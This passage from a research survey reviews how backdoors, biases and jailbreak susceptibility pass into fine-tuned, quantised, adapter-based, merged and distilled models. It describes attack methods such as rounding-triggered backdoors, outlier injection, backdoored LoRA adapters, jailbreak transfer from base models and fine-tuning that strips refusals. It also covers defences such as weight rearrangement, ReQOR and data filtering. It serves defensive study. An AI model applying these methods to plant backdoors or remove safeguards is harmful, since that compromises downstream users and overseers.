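| Food101 | 99.8% → 40.2% | 99.2% → 89.6% | 0.6% → 99.6% |
| OxfordPets | 99.4% → 57.0% | 98.8% → 91.2% | 0.1% → 99.6% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 97.9% → 63.6% | 99.9% → 74.2% | 0.2% → 99.7% |

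Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed within two percentage points of a clean model's. Without the simulated fine-tuning, the backdoor was already active in 85.0% of cases before any user modified the model. The simulation therefore hides the backdoor from anyone who inspects only the base model, because the behaviour is not yet present there.

The user's choice of training method had little effect on the attack's success rate. The lowest rate was 94.1%, when the user trained only a set of extra inputs without changing the weights. Training every weight gave 96.5%, and a learning rate ten times higher gave 95.7%. However, the team ran these variations in an easier setting, where the attacker had half the classes of Caltech101 and the user had the other half.

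In the experiments, the target was always the first class in the dataset, but a real attacker would have to choose a target before knowing which classes the user has. Li and colleagues argue that the base model represents a concept such as "dog" in much the same way in any dataset. This would help the attacker only if the user's task includes dogs.

The same approach works on language models. In *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) also simulated the user's training while preparing the base model. Depending on the version, fine-tuning the model on harmless data made it insert advertisements, refuse reasonable requests or become easier to jailbreak. Fine-tuning replaces the trigger, so the unwanted behaviour can then appear in ordinary use, where somebody is more likely to notice it.

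### Base models that leak the user's data

An altered base model can also cause fine-tuning to compromise the user's privacy. In the bank's case, the data at risk would be its customers' loan applications.

Membership inference is a privacy attack that tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. A model usually has a lower loss on records it has trained on, but the difference is often too small to be useful. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Yuxin Wen and colleagues (2024) altered base models so that the loss on chosen records was abnormal before fine-tuning. This widened the gap in loss between chosen records that were used in fine-tuning and those that were not, so an attacker who could only query the fine-tuned model could tell much more reliably which of them the user had trained on.

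Feng and Tramèr (2024), in a separate paper with the same main title, recovered whole training examples from the fine-tuned weights. When the ReLU unit described earlier responds to a training example *x*, the gradient for its bias *b* is some number *g*, and the gradient for its weights *v* is *g* times *x*, so dividing the change in *v* by the change in *b* gives back *x*. In normal training, updates from thousands of examples mix in the same weights. To prevent this, Feng and Tramèr built units that respond to one example and then shut off, so the record of that example stays in the weights until the attacker reads it.

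Differential privacy limits such leaks. A training method is differentially private, with parameter ε, if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most *e*^ε (most practical versions allow a small probability of exceeding this). Developers usually achieve this by capping the size of each example's gradient and adding random noise. The guarantee holds whatever weights the training starts from, so a malicious base model cannot break it.

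How well differential privacy protects a record depends on ε. If an attacker starts with even odds that the record was in the training data, they can become at most 73% certain when ε is 1, but up to 99.97% certain when ε is 8. Developers sometimes accept a high ε because known attacks on models that haven't been tampered with fall far short of this limit. Feng and Tramèr showed that attacks through a corrupted base model can come close to it, so a high ε that seems safe in practice may not be safe when the base model is untrusted.

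In *PreCurious* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker publishes both a language model and plausible advice on how to fine-tune it. Differential privacy reduced membership inference, but an attacker who also had a copy of the data with the sensitive details blanked out could still extract some of those details, even under a strict privacy setting. Differential privacy's guarantee applies to one record at a time, so it gives less protection to a detail that appears in many records.

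### What determines whether a backdoor survives

The choice of which weights to train has the clearest effect on whether a backdoor survives. It reduced the latent backdoor in the face model from full strength to zero, and moving INFUSE between components changed its success rate from 95.3% to 10.8%. Users could defend against backdoors by deliberately training the parts that usually change least. This would probably reduce accuracy somewhat, as it did in the face model, and an attacker who expected it could prepare for it.

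The evidence on learning rate and amount of data is less consistent. The backdoor that Souly and colleagues put in Llama almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples, and the image classifier that Bober-Irizar and colleagues altered by hand lost its backdoor after one pass through the new data. But Dormant Backdoor barely weakened when the user trained for 50 passes instead of 20, and the agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned during pretraining became more likely to run the malicious command after their first round of clean training. The bank therefore could not assume that its model is safe after training it on any given amount of clean data.

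Some attacks work better when the user's task is similar to the attacker's. In the CLIP experiments, plain poisoning kept a success rate of 69–99% when the user's classes came from the same dataset as the attacker's, compared with 4–64% when they came from a different one. But BadCLIP did better on the unfamiliar dataset in two cases out of five, and Kurita and colleagues' plain attack failed when the two datasets were closest in subject. Their formula suggests that a backdoor's survival depends on whether training on the two tasks moves the weights in compatible directions, which a shared subject does not guarantee.

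Much of the remaining disagreement between results comes from differences in who designed the attack and for what purpose. Plain poisoning had success rates between 4.3% and 100% after fine-tuning in these studies, while attacks designed with fine-tuning in mind usually stayed above 90%. The low figures for older attacks mostly come from papers introducing a competing attack, whose researchers had more reason to tune their own method than the older one. MetaBackdoor's 40% and INFUSE's 95.3% are also hard to compare because the model, trigger, change of task and definition of success all differed. Li and colleagues varied the user's training settings one at a time, but only on one dataset and for an attack built to withstand them.

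## Ordinary weaknesses inherited and safeguards lost in fine-tuning

Weaknesses that nobody planted, such as a misleading shortcut learned from the training data, often survive fine-tuning. As with backdoors, the user's examples don't expose the weakness, so training doesn't correct it. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards.

### How a bias reaches a fine-tuned model

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, begin with a linear classifier, which has weights *w* and sorts inputs *x* into two classes, labelled *y* = 0 or 1. When the classifier trains on one example, gradient descent moves *w* by a multiple of

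(σ(*w*·*x*) − *y*) *x*,

where σ(*w*·*x*) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the label is 1. The part in brackets is a single number, so each step moves the weights along the line given by that example. If a bank fine-tunes on 200 loan applications with 1,000 features each, training can change the weights in at most 200 independent directions. In at least 800 others, the weights stay exactly as they were in the base model, however long the training lasts. A bias that lies in one of those directions survives.

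There is no such simple guarantee for deep networks, so the team ran experiments with image classifiers. They planted a bias by adding a yellow square to some pictures of dogs. The bias carried over to new tasks, though less strongly when the team fine-tuned every layer. Adding the square to more of the original pictures made the base model more sensitive to it but had no consistent effect on the fine-tuned models.

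Natural features behaved in much the same way. The team trained a base model on pictures in which dogs, but never cats, appeared with people. They then fine-tuned it on pictures of cats and dogs without people. A person in a picture still strongly affected the new model's answers, even when the team had fine-tuned all the layers.

The most realistic test used unmodified ImageNet. Its classes include tennis balls and chain-link fences, so models trained on it associate a yellow circle with tennis balls and a chain-like pattern with fences. The team fine-tuned such a model on CIFAR-10, which has neither class, and then laid the circle or the pattern over the test pictures. This skewed the model's answers towards certain classes. A model trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 spread its answers to the same altered pictures nearly evenly across the classes, so the bias must have come from ImageNet.

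Users can sometimes correct a bias by choosing their data carefully. When the team spread the yellow square evenly across all the classes in the new dataset, training every layer removed the bias, but training only the last one did not. In another experiment, a base model had learned to associate men with old faces and women with young ones. Retraining its last layer on equal numbers of old and young men and women did not remove the association. The last layer can only recombine the features it receives, and the earlier layers may already have mixed age with gender.

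### Weaknesses in clean models that work like backdoors

A model trained honestly on clean data can also contain something very close to a backdoor. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2024), Tao, Cheng and colleagues examined 54 normally trained models from trusted sources (40 image classifiers and 14 language models). They looked for a single rule for altering inputs that would make an otherwise accurate model put most altered inputs in the same wrong class, while a person would still classify them correctly.

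The team used optimisation to search clean models for working versions of the trigger types in 20 published backdoor attacks. They accepted a version only if it changed the input no more than the original attack did. They found 315 such weaknesses, with at least one in every model. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 93.8% of 50,000 test images to the same wrong class. The planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6%. In one language model that judged whether film reviews were positive, adding one ordinary word could change the verdict on 90% of the test reviews.

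The total of 315 depends on a generous definition. One form of trigger, which replaces half the picture with half of another, succeeded 99.95% of the time on the CIFAR-10 classifiers. Tao and colleagues do not find this surprising, and a person might well hesitate over such a picture too. Another form, which slightly warps the image, succeeded only 31.5% of the time. But small patches averaged 88.3%, which is hard to explain away. There was a hint of the same weakness in the ROBBIN memory attack, whose trigger often misled an unaltered classifier.

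These weaknesses seem to come mainly from the training data. Tao and colleagues trained three models on different random selections of 80% of the same dataset. Patches made for one worked on the other two 81–96% of the time. Most triggers made with three particular models also worked more than 70% of the time on models with other architectures. Among the exceptions, triggers made on an older design rarely fooled a vision transformer, a newer kind of image model. Two models can therefore share a weakness without sharing any weights, and a complete family tree would not reveal that connection.

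The team did not adapt the models to new tasks, so the study does not measure inheritance directly. They tested a repair method that switches off inactive units and then fine-tunes the model on clean pictures, but it hardly removed the weaknesses. Retraining one classifier on pictures with freshly generated patches worked better, reducing the success rate of patches from 95% to 27% and accuracy on ordinary pictures from 93.1% to 91.0%. Triggers made from half of another picture still succeeded every time.

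### Jailbreaks prepared on the base model

For chatbots, the most worrying inherited weakness is susceptibility to jailbreaks. If a bank builds its private chatbot on a public base model, an attacker can develop jailbreak prompts on that model instead of risking many failed attempts on the chatbot itself.

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested this with eight public chat models from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemma and Baichuan families. They fine-tuned each model separately on five datasets (two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics), producing 40 derived models. The attacker knew which base model the target came from and had white-box access to that base model, but never queried the target while preparing the prompts.

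The researchers measured the transfer success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the prepared jailbreak prompt works on both the base model and the derived one. A language model judged whether each answer was harmful. Without a jailbreak prompt, both models refused nearly all of the test requests, so the successes were due to the prompts.

Tan and colleagues first wrote the prompts with a standard automated method. Prompts prepared on a model's own base worked much better than those prepared on an unrelated one, but still failed most of the time. The team then asked whether anything inside the base model distinguishes the prompts that transfer from those that do not.

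At each layer, a language model represents a prompt as a list of numbers *h*. A linear classifier, or probe, multiplies these by fixed weights, adds a constant and predicts that the prompt will transfer if

*u*·*h* + *c* > 0.

The team trained probes with labels from four of the five derived models and tested them on the fifth. For models derived from Llama 2 7B, the probes were right about 75% of the time or more from roughly the 15th layer onward. They also worked when the fifth model was the only one trained on mathematics. The base model's internal states therefore contain information about which jailbreaks will survive fine-tuning.

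An attacker can also exploit the direction *u*. The team's attack searches for wording that defeats the base model and moves its internal states in the directions associated with transfer. The table gives the average transfer success rate over the five derived models, and its last column shows the effect of the team's defence. SCAV was the strongest older method on average when the attacker had access only to the base model.

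| Base model | SCAV | New attack | New attack against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.0% | 69.6% | 18.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 26.2% | 62.6% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.8% | 75.8% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 76.4% | 89.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 53.8% | 71.0% | 26.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.6% | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 42.6% | 67.2% | 23.4% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 70.8% | 85.6% | 33.8% |

The gain over SCAV ranged from 12.6 percentage points for DeepSeek to 41.6 for Llama 2 7B.

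Some of this success does not depend on a shared base model. When the team prepared prompts on one base model and tried them on derivatives of another, many combinations still worked more than 60% of the time. A matching base usually gave the best result. For instance, prompts prepared on Llama 2 13B worked on 62% of requests to one of its own derivatives, but on only about 37% for derivatives of other models. The inherited part of the weakness is roughly the difference between such figures, which is smaller than the headline rates suggest.

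Some of the successes were also less harmful than others. Two people read 50 successful answers from a derivative of Llama 2 7B and found specific, usable instructions in 37 of them. The other 13 were vague or incomplete. If that sample is typical, about 51% of requests to this derivative produced usable instructions, compared with its 69% success rate.

The way the user adapts the model makes little difference to its vulnerability. Quantised copies and derivatives made with LoRA adapters were about as vulnerable as fully fine-tuned models. Further training on human preferences lowered the attack success rate by 5 to 13 points. The rate was 52–64% for models with 70 billion weights, though the team fine-tuned these only with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged.

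Attackers may be able to learn fairly easily which base model a company used. Some companies announce it, and Tan and colleagues cite research that identified the base from a model's answers with more than 90% accuracy. An attacker who can also query the target model succeeds more often. For Llama 2 7B, querying raised the success rate from 66–78% to 75–85%, depending on the derivative.

### A defence that rearranges the weights

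Tan and colleagues' defence alters the base model's weights before fine-tuning without changing its answers. Suppose part of a network computes *W*₂·*f*(*W*₁*x*), where *f* acts on each number separately. Reordering the rows of *W*₁ and the columns of *W*₂ in the same way leaves the result unchanged. The defence does this throughout the network. It also multiplies some weights by random factors and divides matching weights by the same factors, so the effects cancel. The company then fine-tunes the altered copy and keeps the alterations secret.

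This cut the transfer success rate to 16–34%. The older defences the team tried reduced it much less. For example, adding 1,000 examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data lowered the rate for DeepSeek only from 89.0% to 75.4%.

In the team's tests on Llama 2 7B, the defence had little effect on ordinary performance. Accuracy on school mathematics was 29.3% with the defence and 28.3% without it. The share of answers containing valid code fell from 83.1% to 80.0% on one dataset and from 100.0% to 96.1% on another.

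It is unclear why the defence works. The rearranged model answers every prompt as the original does, so until fine-tuning begins, a jailbreak for one also works on the other. Any protection must therefore come from fine-tuning changing the two models differently. Reordering alone should not cause this, because gradient descent treats units the same way whatever their order. The random scaling can, but Tan and colleagues did not test the two steps separately.

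The defence also depends on secrecy. An attacker who guessed at the rearrangement ten times achieved at most 38% on any derivative. But someone with white-box access to the protected model could work out an approximate rearrangement. The method therefore suits a bank that keeps its model private, but not a volunteer who publishes one.

### Safeguards lost through harmless fine-tuning

Those experiments started from derived models whose safeguards still worked against plain requests. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can weaken such safeguards, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's public service removed most of its safeguards and cost less than $0.20. Harmless data also weakened safeguards. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a popular set of general instructions,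 raised the share of harmful requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered harmfully from 5.5% to 31.8%, and the share for Llama 2 7B from 0.3% to 16.1%.

Tan and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, but their version refused every harmful request in a plain test. The two results may conflict less than they appear to, because the training settings and the tests differed. The 2023 team wrote requests covering many kinds of prohibited use, while Tan and colleagues used a standard list of blunt requests and a judge that ignored vague or very short answers.

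*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) attributed much of the safety damage from fine-tuning to poor choices of learning rate, batch size and number of steps. Better choices reduced unsafe responses from 16% to about 5% with no loss of performance on the user's task. A developer might therefore avoid most of the problem without any special safety method.

How much fine-tuning weakens refusals also depends on the data. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Offset Learning* that training on ordinary harmless data largely preserves refusals in recent Llama and Qwen models. They also point out that some datasets used in earlier studies of "benign" fine-tuning contain examples that content filters flag. But they found that training on harmless requests the model would at first refuse, paired with ordinary helpful answers, does serious damage. It teaches the model to answer where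 it used to refuse, and the change can spread to harmful requests.

The loss of refusals spreads to harmful requests only under certain conditions. In two of the team's training sets, Llama 3.1 8B initially refused 94% and 91% of the harmless requests. After training, it answered 5% of harmful test requests without a refusal phrase with the first set and 69% with the second. The requests in the first set shared a superficial feature, so the model could learn a narrow exception. The second set had no such shortcut, and the model became less likely to refuse in general. The team ran each condition only once, but the gap is too wide to dismiss easily.

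A company that offers fine-tuning as a service cannot rely on screening customers' data for harmful content, because these examples contain none. Checking beforehand how often the model refuses the examples would help only partly, since the two sets above had nearly the same refusal rate. Mixing in ordinary harmless data reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

Models that handle sound and pictures have similar problems. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the success rate of jailbreaks from single digits to as much as 87.12%. That is a worst case, because the researchers chose the recordings for their effect. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, is closer to everyday use. It found that routine fine-tuning could bring back harmful output while image quality and adherence to the prompt stayed the same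 or improved, so a developer who checked only those qualities would miss the problem.

### Why refusals are fragile, and how far they can be repaired

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations for this fragility. One is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply. A model that begins with an apology will go on to refuse, but fine-tuning on helpful replies makes it more likely to begin by answering, and it then tends to continue. Other research has found that refusals depend on a small fraction of the weights, and that models tend to revert towards what they learned in pretraining, which involved far more data than safety training. Similarity between the user's data and the safety data also seems to matter. These explanations are compatible, but none alone predicts which dataset will cause damage.

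If refusals weaken, a developer can train them again. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues showed in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that adding a few hundred safety examples to the fine-tuning data, about 3% of the total, made models substantially safer. This needs little extra data, but restoring refusals to plain requests does not remove inherited jailbreaks. Tan and colleagues added 1,000 refusals from the same research, and most of their jailbreak prompts still worked.

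Repair is also less complete when the earlier training was harmful. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a model, after such training, described a photograph falsely and received a misalignment score of 95. Further training on harmless data reduced the score to 55, but the new description was judgmental and relied on stereotypes. One example cannot show how common such incomplete repair is.

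### Training safeguards to resist tampering

A careful developer can choose good settings and add safety examples, but neither helps against someone who wants to remove the safeguards, such as the people who publish "uncensored" derivatives. Anyone with a copy of the weights can keep training the model until it stops refusing requests, so some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive such training.

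The best-known method is TAR, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced in 2024 in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It trains the model against simulated attackers:

1. A temporary copy of the model goes through some steps of fine-tuning on harmful data, as an attacker's copy would.
2. The method measures how far the simulated attack has succeeded in restoring the unwanted ability.
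3. It adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less, while a second measurement keeps the model useful for ordinary tasks.

In symbols, it looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · *L*_tamper(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · *L*_retain(θ).

The first term is low when the safeguard still holds after the attack, and the second is low when the model keeps its ordinary abilities. The two constants set the balance between these terms. Dormant Backdoor uses much the same procedure to plant a backdoor.

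The first version of the TAR paper claimed that safeguards could withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps, but a later version claimed only hundreds. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, published by Qi, Wei and colleagues in late 2024, re-examined TAR and a similar method called RepNoise. It found that small changes to the attack, such as a different random seed or different training settings, could defeat protections that had looked durable. The original tests had shown only that particular attacks failed, not that all practical attacks would fail.

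An attacker can choose the data, the learning rate, the number of steps and which weights to train. The defender can simulate only some combinations, and only for a limited number of steps, because every simulated attack adds computation to training. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested methods for removing dangerous knowledge from trained models, including TAR. They concluded that fine-tuning could easily undo the leading methods within 16 steps.

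### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Safety training usually suppresses knowledge without removing it, so an attacker only needs to undo the suppression. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from acquiring the knowledge at all. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text that could help someone develop biological weapons. They used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents, then examined those more closely with a trained classifier. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

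The filtered models did poorly on a test of knowledge related to biological threats, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. When the team then tried to teach the missing knowledge through fine-tuning, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Existing methods applied after pretraining withstood less than a tenth as much.

Step counts from different studies are not directly comparable, because a step can contain any amount of text (about 30,000 tokens on average here). The step count also comes from the team that built the defence, as the early figures for TAR did. But there is clearer reason to expect this kind of resistance to last, because an attacker has to collect the missing material and teach it to the model, which takes more data and computing power than restoring a suppressed ability. A filter for this purpose may also tolerate more mistakes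 than a filter against poisoned documents, since a few missed pages are unlikely to teach a model a whole technical subject.

O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could still use dangerous material placed in the prompt, as might happen when a chatbot has access to a search tool. Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing behaviour that needs no specialist knowledge, such as writing abusive text. It has to happen before pretraining, so it cannot protect models already published.

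## Experiments on quantised, merged, adapted and distilled models

In the earlier example, a volunteer compresses the laboratory's model before the bank downloads it. The volunteer does no training and may be honest, but rounding the weights can still activate a backdoor that was inactive in the original.

### How rounding can activate a backdoor

If a compressed format can store only multiples of 0.25, every weight between 0.125 and 0.375 is rounded to 0.25. An attacker can move a weight anywhere in that range, which changes how the full-precision model behaves but leaves the compressed model the same.

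Imagine a tiny loan model that approves an application if *w*₁ × income − *w*₂ × debt is above zero. The attacker publishes it with *w*₁ = 0.15 and *w*₂ = 0.35. For an applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 3, the two versions disagree:

- Full precision: 0.15 × 4 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.45, so the model rejects the application.
- Compressed: 0.25 × 4 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.25, so the model approves it.

*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for a whole network. If the format's steps are *s* apart, every weight between *ŵ* − *s*/2 and *ŵ* + *s*/2 rounds to *ŵ*. The attacker first trains a model to misbehave, then works out this range for each of its weights. They then train the model to behave well, moving any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest edge. The resulting full-precision model behaves well but still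 rounds to the malicious one.

Researchers first planted such backdoors in image classifiers and later in language models (*Quantization as a Malicious Task*, 2026). Dardini and colleagues trained two translation models to confuse friend and enemy in military messages. Neither model did this in the test at full precision, but after compression they swapped 56–85% of the relevant terms. The test messages came from the same templates as the training messages, which probably made the behaviour easier to learn.

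An attack may have little effect if the attacker guesses the wrong compression method. The team prepared the same two models for an 8-bit format, then compressed them to three 4-bit formats instead. One model still swapped 46% of terms in one of these formats, but 5% in the other two. The other model swapped 5–6% in all three.

### The attack on GGUF files

Most quantised models on Hugging Face use GGUF, and its popular "k-quant" methods are harder to attack. The software searches for the scale that gives the smallest overall error in each block of weights, so changing one weight can alter how others in the block are rounded. An attacker therefore cannot calculate exactly how far each weight can change without altering its quantised value.

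Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, used a narrower range that usually works. If quantisation turns a weight of 0.30 into 0.25, they let the weight move only between those two values. They also froze the weights that determine the scales, which raised the attack's success rate from 4.7% to 78.1% in one 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B.

The team attacked three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using nine GGUF data types that store each weight in roughly 2 to 6 bits. Depending on the scenario, the compressed model wrote insecure code, worked a restaurant chain's name into its replies, or refused reasonable requests. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B when the team prepared a single model for all nine data types.

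| Measure | Original model | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, compressed (range over nine types) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code without detected vulnerabilities | 71.5% | 100.0% | 11.3–44.4% |
| Replies naming the restaurant chain | 0.1% | 0.9% | 23.9–85.9% |
| Refusals of reasonable requests | 0.7% | 1.6% | 21.1–31.7% |

The paper's main results are gaps of 88.7, 85.0 and 30.1 percentage points between full precision and the worst-affected data type. The attack was weaker in the other data types but worked to some extent in all of them. At full precision, the attacked model wrote secure code more often than the original, so a developer comparing the two would have had a reason to prefer the attacked one.

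Egashira and colleagues also tampered with four smaller chat models so that they would lose their safeguards when compressed. At full precision, the models complied with 0–15% of harmful requests, but after 4-bit compression they complied with 75–94%. A volunteer who made the compressed copy would have followed the normal procedure, and nothing in the record of the conversion would look wrong.

### Repairing a compressed model

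The simplest defence is to add a little random noise to the weights before rounding them. The noise pushes some weights across a rounding boundary, so the compressed model differs slightly from the one the attacker prepared. Egashira and colleagues found that this could restore code security, but Qwen2.5-3B needed about ten times as much noise as Llama 3.1 8B, and too much noise damaged the model. A user who doesn't know whether there is a backdoor has no obvious way to choose the amount.

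A newer attack, called outlier injection, mostly withstands such noise. Compression software often sets the step size according to the largest weight in a block. If that weight is 0.7 and the format allows seven steps on each side of zero, each step is 0.1. If an attacker adds a weight of 70, each step becomes 10, and all the ordinary weights in the block round to zero, even if noise has shifted them slightly.

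Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, proposed a repair that does not depend on how the attacker exploited the rounding. For each layer, they feed the same input *z* to the full-precision version *f*_F and the compressed version *f*_Q, and record how the outputs differ. They repeat this with inputs from 50 harmless prompts and find the directions in which the outputs differ most. The repaired layer computes

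*f*_Q(*z*) + *P*(*f*_F(*z*) − *f*_Q(*z*)),

where *P* keeps only the part of the difference that lies in those directions. The correction takes the form of a small adapter, so the user does not have to keep the full-precision model.

Without a defence, outlier injection succeeded 68.2% of the time across eight setups. Noise reduced this to 58.7%, while with QuantGuard, which adjusts whether weights round up or down, it was 69.4%. ReQOR reduced it to 6.9% with 32 directions per layer and 0.3% with all of them. Using every direction increased the average memory needed by the four models in the main tests from 2.8 to 4.9 gigabytes, losing much of the memory that compression had saved, while using 32 increased it to only 2.9.

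Against older attacks, noise and QuantGuard often did about as well as ReQOR, but they reduced the models' general ability more. The main tests used three formats simpler than GGUF, so they do not show how well the repair works on GGUF. Seo and colleagues also did not test ReQOR against attackers who know about it and try to keep the differences small on harmless prompts. The method cannot help if the full-precision model already misbehaves, because it uses that model as the standard of good behaviour.

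### Backdoors in downloaded adapters

A layer with an adapter computes with *W* + *BA*, so a backdoor in *BA* affects the combined model even when *W* is exactly what the laboratory released.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, further trained three clean adapters so that a content moderator labelled certain prohibited requests as safe, a financial tool labelled negative news as neutral, and an assistant that selects software functions chose the wrong one. With ordinary poisoning, the adapters gave the attacker's answer for 94–99.7% of the targeted inputs, but they also did so at full precision, where a tester could notice.

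The team's own attack, QHijack-LoRA, hides the behaviour until somebody compresses the base model. Compression changes *W* by a rounding error *R*, so the layer then computes

(*W* + *R* + *BA*)*x*.

The attacker can calculate *R* in advance because the base model and the common compression methods are public. They train the adapter to give the correct answer when *R* is absent and the wrong one when it is present. Once the base is compressed, the backdoor responds to the subject of the input, so the user does not have to type a trigger phrase.

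At full precision, the three adapters gave the attacker's answer for 0–7.3% of targeted inputs. The moderator had the highest rate, but a version without the attack made the same mistake equally often. With the five 4-bit compression methods the attacker had trained for, the rate rose to 48–100%. It was 40–78% with other 4-bit software and 12–16% with an 8-bit method.

Merging the adapter into the base model before compressing it changes the rounding error that the attack relies on. This reduced the attack's average success rate from 75–99% to 43–63%, depending on the task. However, the attack still succeeded 98.4% of the time with one combination, so merging first is not a dependable defence.

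Li and colleagues recommend testing an adapter on the same inputs with the full-precision base model and with the compressed one. The tester groups the inputs by their correct answer and counts how often a correct decision becomes wrong. With 60 inputs per group, the test detected the attack in 99–100% of trials and wrongly rejected a benign adapter in at most 4%. For two of the three tasks, however, it rejected an adapter only if more than half the decisions in some group went wrong, and a backdoor aimed at one narrow subject could affect far fewer.

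### Combining adapters and merging models

People sometimes attach several adapters to the same model. If the software adds two together, the layer computes (*W* + *B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂)*x*, and a malicious adapter keeps its full strength. If the software averages the products *B*₁*A*₁ and *B*₂*A*₂, each adapter keeps half its strength. If it averages the thin matrices *B* and *A* separately, each adapter's original product *BA* is reduced to a quarter, and the result includes mixed terms that neither adapter contained.

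Averaging whole models has a similar effect. Suppose two people fine-tune copies of a base model with weights θ₀, and their training changes the weights by Δ₁ and Δ₂. The merged model has weights

½(θ₀ + Δ₁) + ½(θ₀ + Δ₂) = θ₀ + ½Δ₁ + ½Δ₂.

Averaging ten models shrinks each model's change to a tenth. A backdoor can disappear well before its change reaches zero, because it works only if it raises the wrong answer's score above the correct answer's. If the correct answer leads by 4 points and the trigger adds 6 to the wrong answer's score, the backdoor works. Halving the change reduces the boost to roughly 3 points, and the correct answer wins. Real networks are not this regular, but experiments show the same kind of threshold.

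Li and colleagues tried weakening their malicious adapters as a possible repair. Halving an adapter's strength gives the same weights as averaging the adapted model with its base, so the results also show how dilution works. The table gives the average success rate over five compression methods.

| Task | Full strength | Three-quarters strength | Half strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | 75.3% | 19.3% | 10.3% |
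| Financial sentiment | 98.5% | 68.3% | 29.7% |
| Function selection | 94.4% | 22.7% | 0.2% |

Dilution can also weaken the skill the user wanted. At half strength, the financial adapter's score on ordinary inputs fell from 87.5 to 65.7 out of 100, although the other two adapters still did well. Merging with a model trained for another task could have different effects, because that model adds its own changes.

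An attacker who expects merging to dilute a change to the weights could double the change before publication. This would cancel out a two-way average, at the risk of making the unmerged model behave oddly. The attacker could also simulate merges during training, with different partners and proportions, and keep adjusting the weights until the backdoor works in most of them. QHijack-LoRA used a similar method for compression, training on artificially varied rounding errors. In the financial task, this raised its success with unfamiliar compression settings from 43% to 75%.

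Attackers may find it easier to do the merging themselves. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) notes that someone can merge a malicious adapter with harmless ones, without further training, and the result keeps both the useful skill and the backdoor. Li and colleagues cite research in which an attacker trained one malicious adapter and spread its backdoor to many others this way. The attacker chooses the proportions and can check that the backdoor works before publishing anything.

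### Traits passed on through distillation

A distilled student learns by imitating its teacher's outputs. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student could acquire a trait from data that appeared unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. A backdoor might therefore pass to a student even if its trigger never came up while the teacher was producing the training data.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe and repeat the experiment:

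1. The teacher receives an instruction to love a certain animal, then continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. The student trains on the remaining sequences without ever seeing the instruction.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues compared these students with others trained on numbers from a teacher that had no such instruction. They also paired teachers and students built on different base models. The trait passed from teacher to student when both started from the same or a closely matched base model, but generally not otherwise.

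A short calculation suggests why the shared starting point matters. Let both models start with weights θ₀, and let the teacher's trait come from a small change Δ. On a given input, the teacher's output then differs from the original by about *J*Δ, where *J* describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights change by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η sets the size of the step. The product of this change with Δ is

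η‖*J*Δ‖²,

which is never negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's trait, and usually moves towards it, even if the input has nothing to do with the trait. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so the guarantee no longer applies. The calculation is only a partial explanation of the animal experiments, because those teachers got their preference from an instruction and not from changed weights.

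The later experiments showed the effect with more animals, but also found strict limits. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats was passed on best with adapters of rank 8 (rank is the number of columns in *B*), and a preference for eagles with rank 64. A preference for dolphins was not passed on at any rank. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead of an adapter, the effect disappeared. They also found it in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1.

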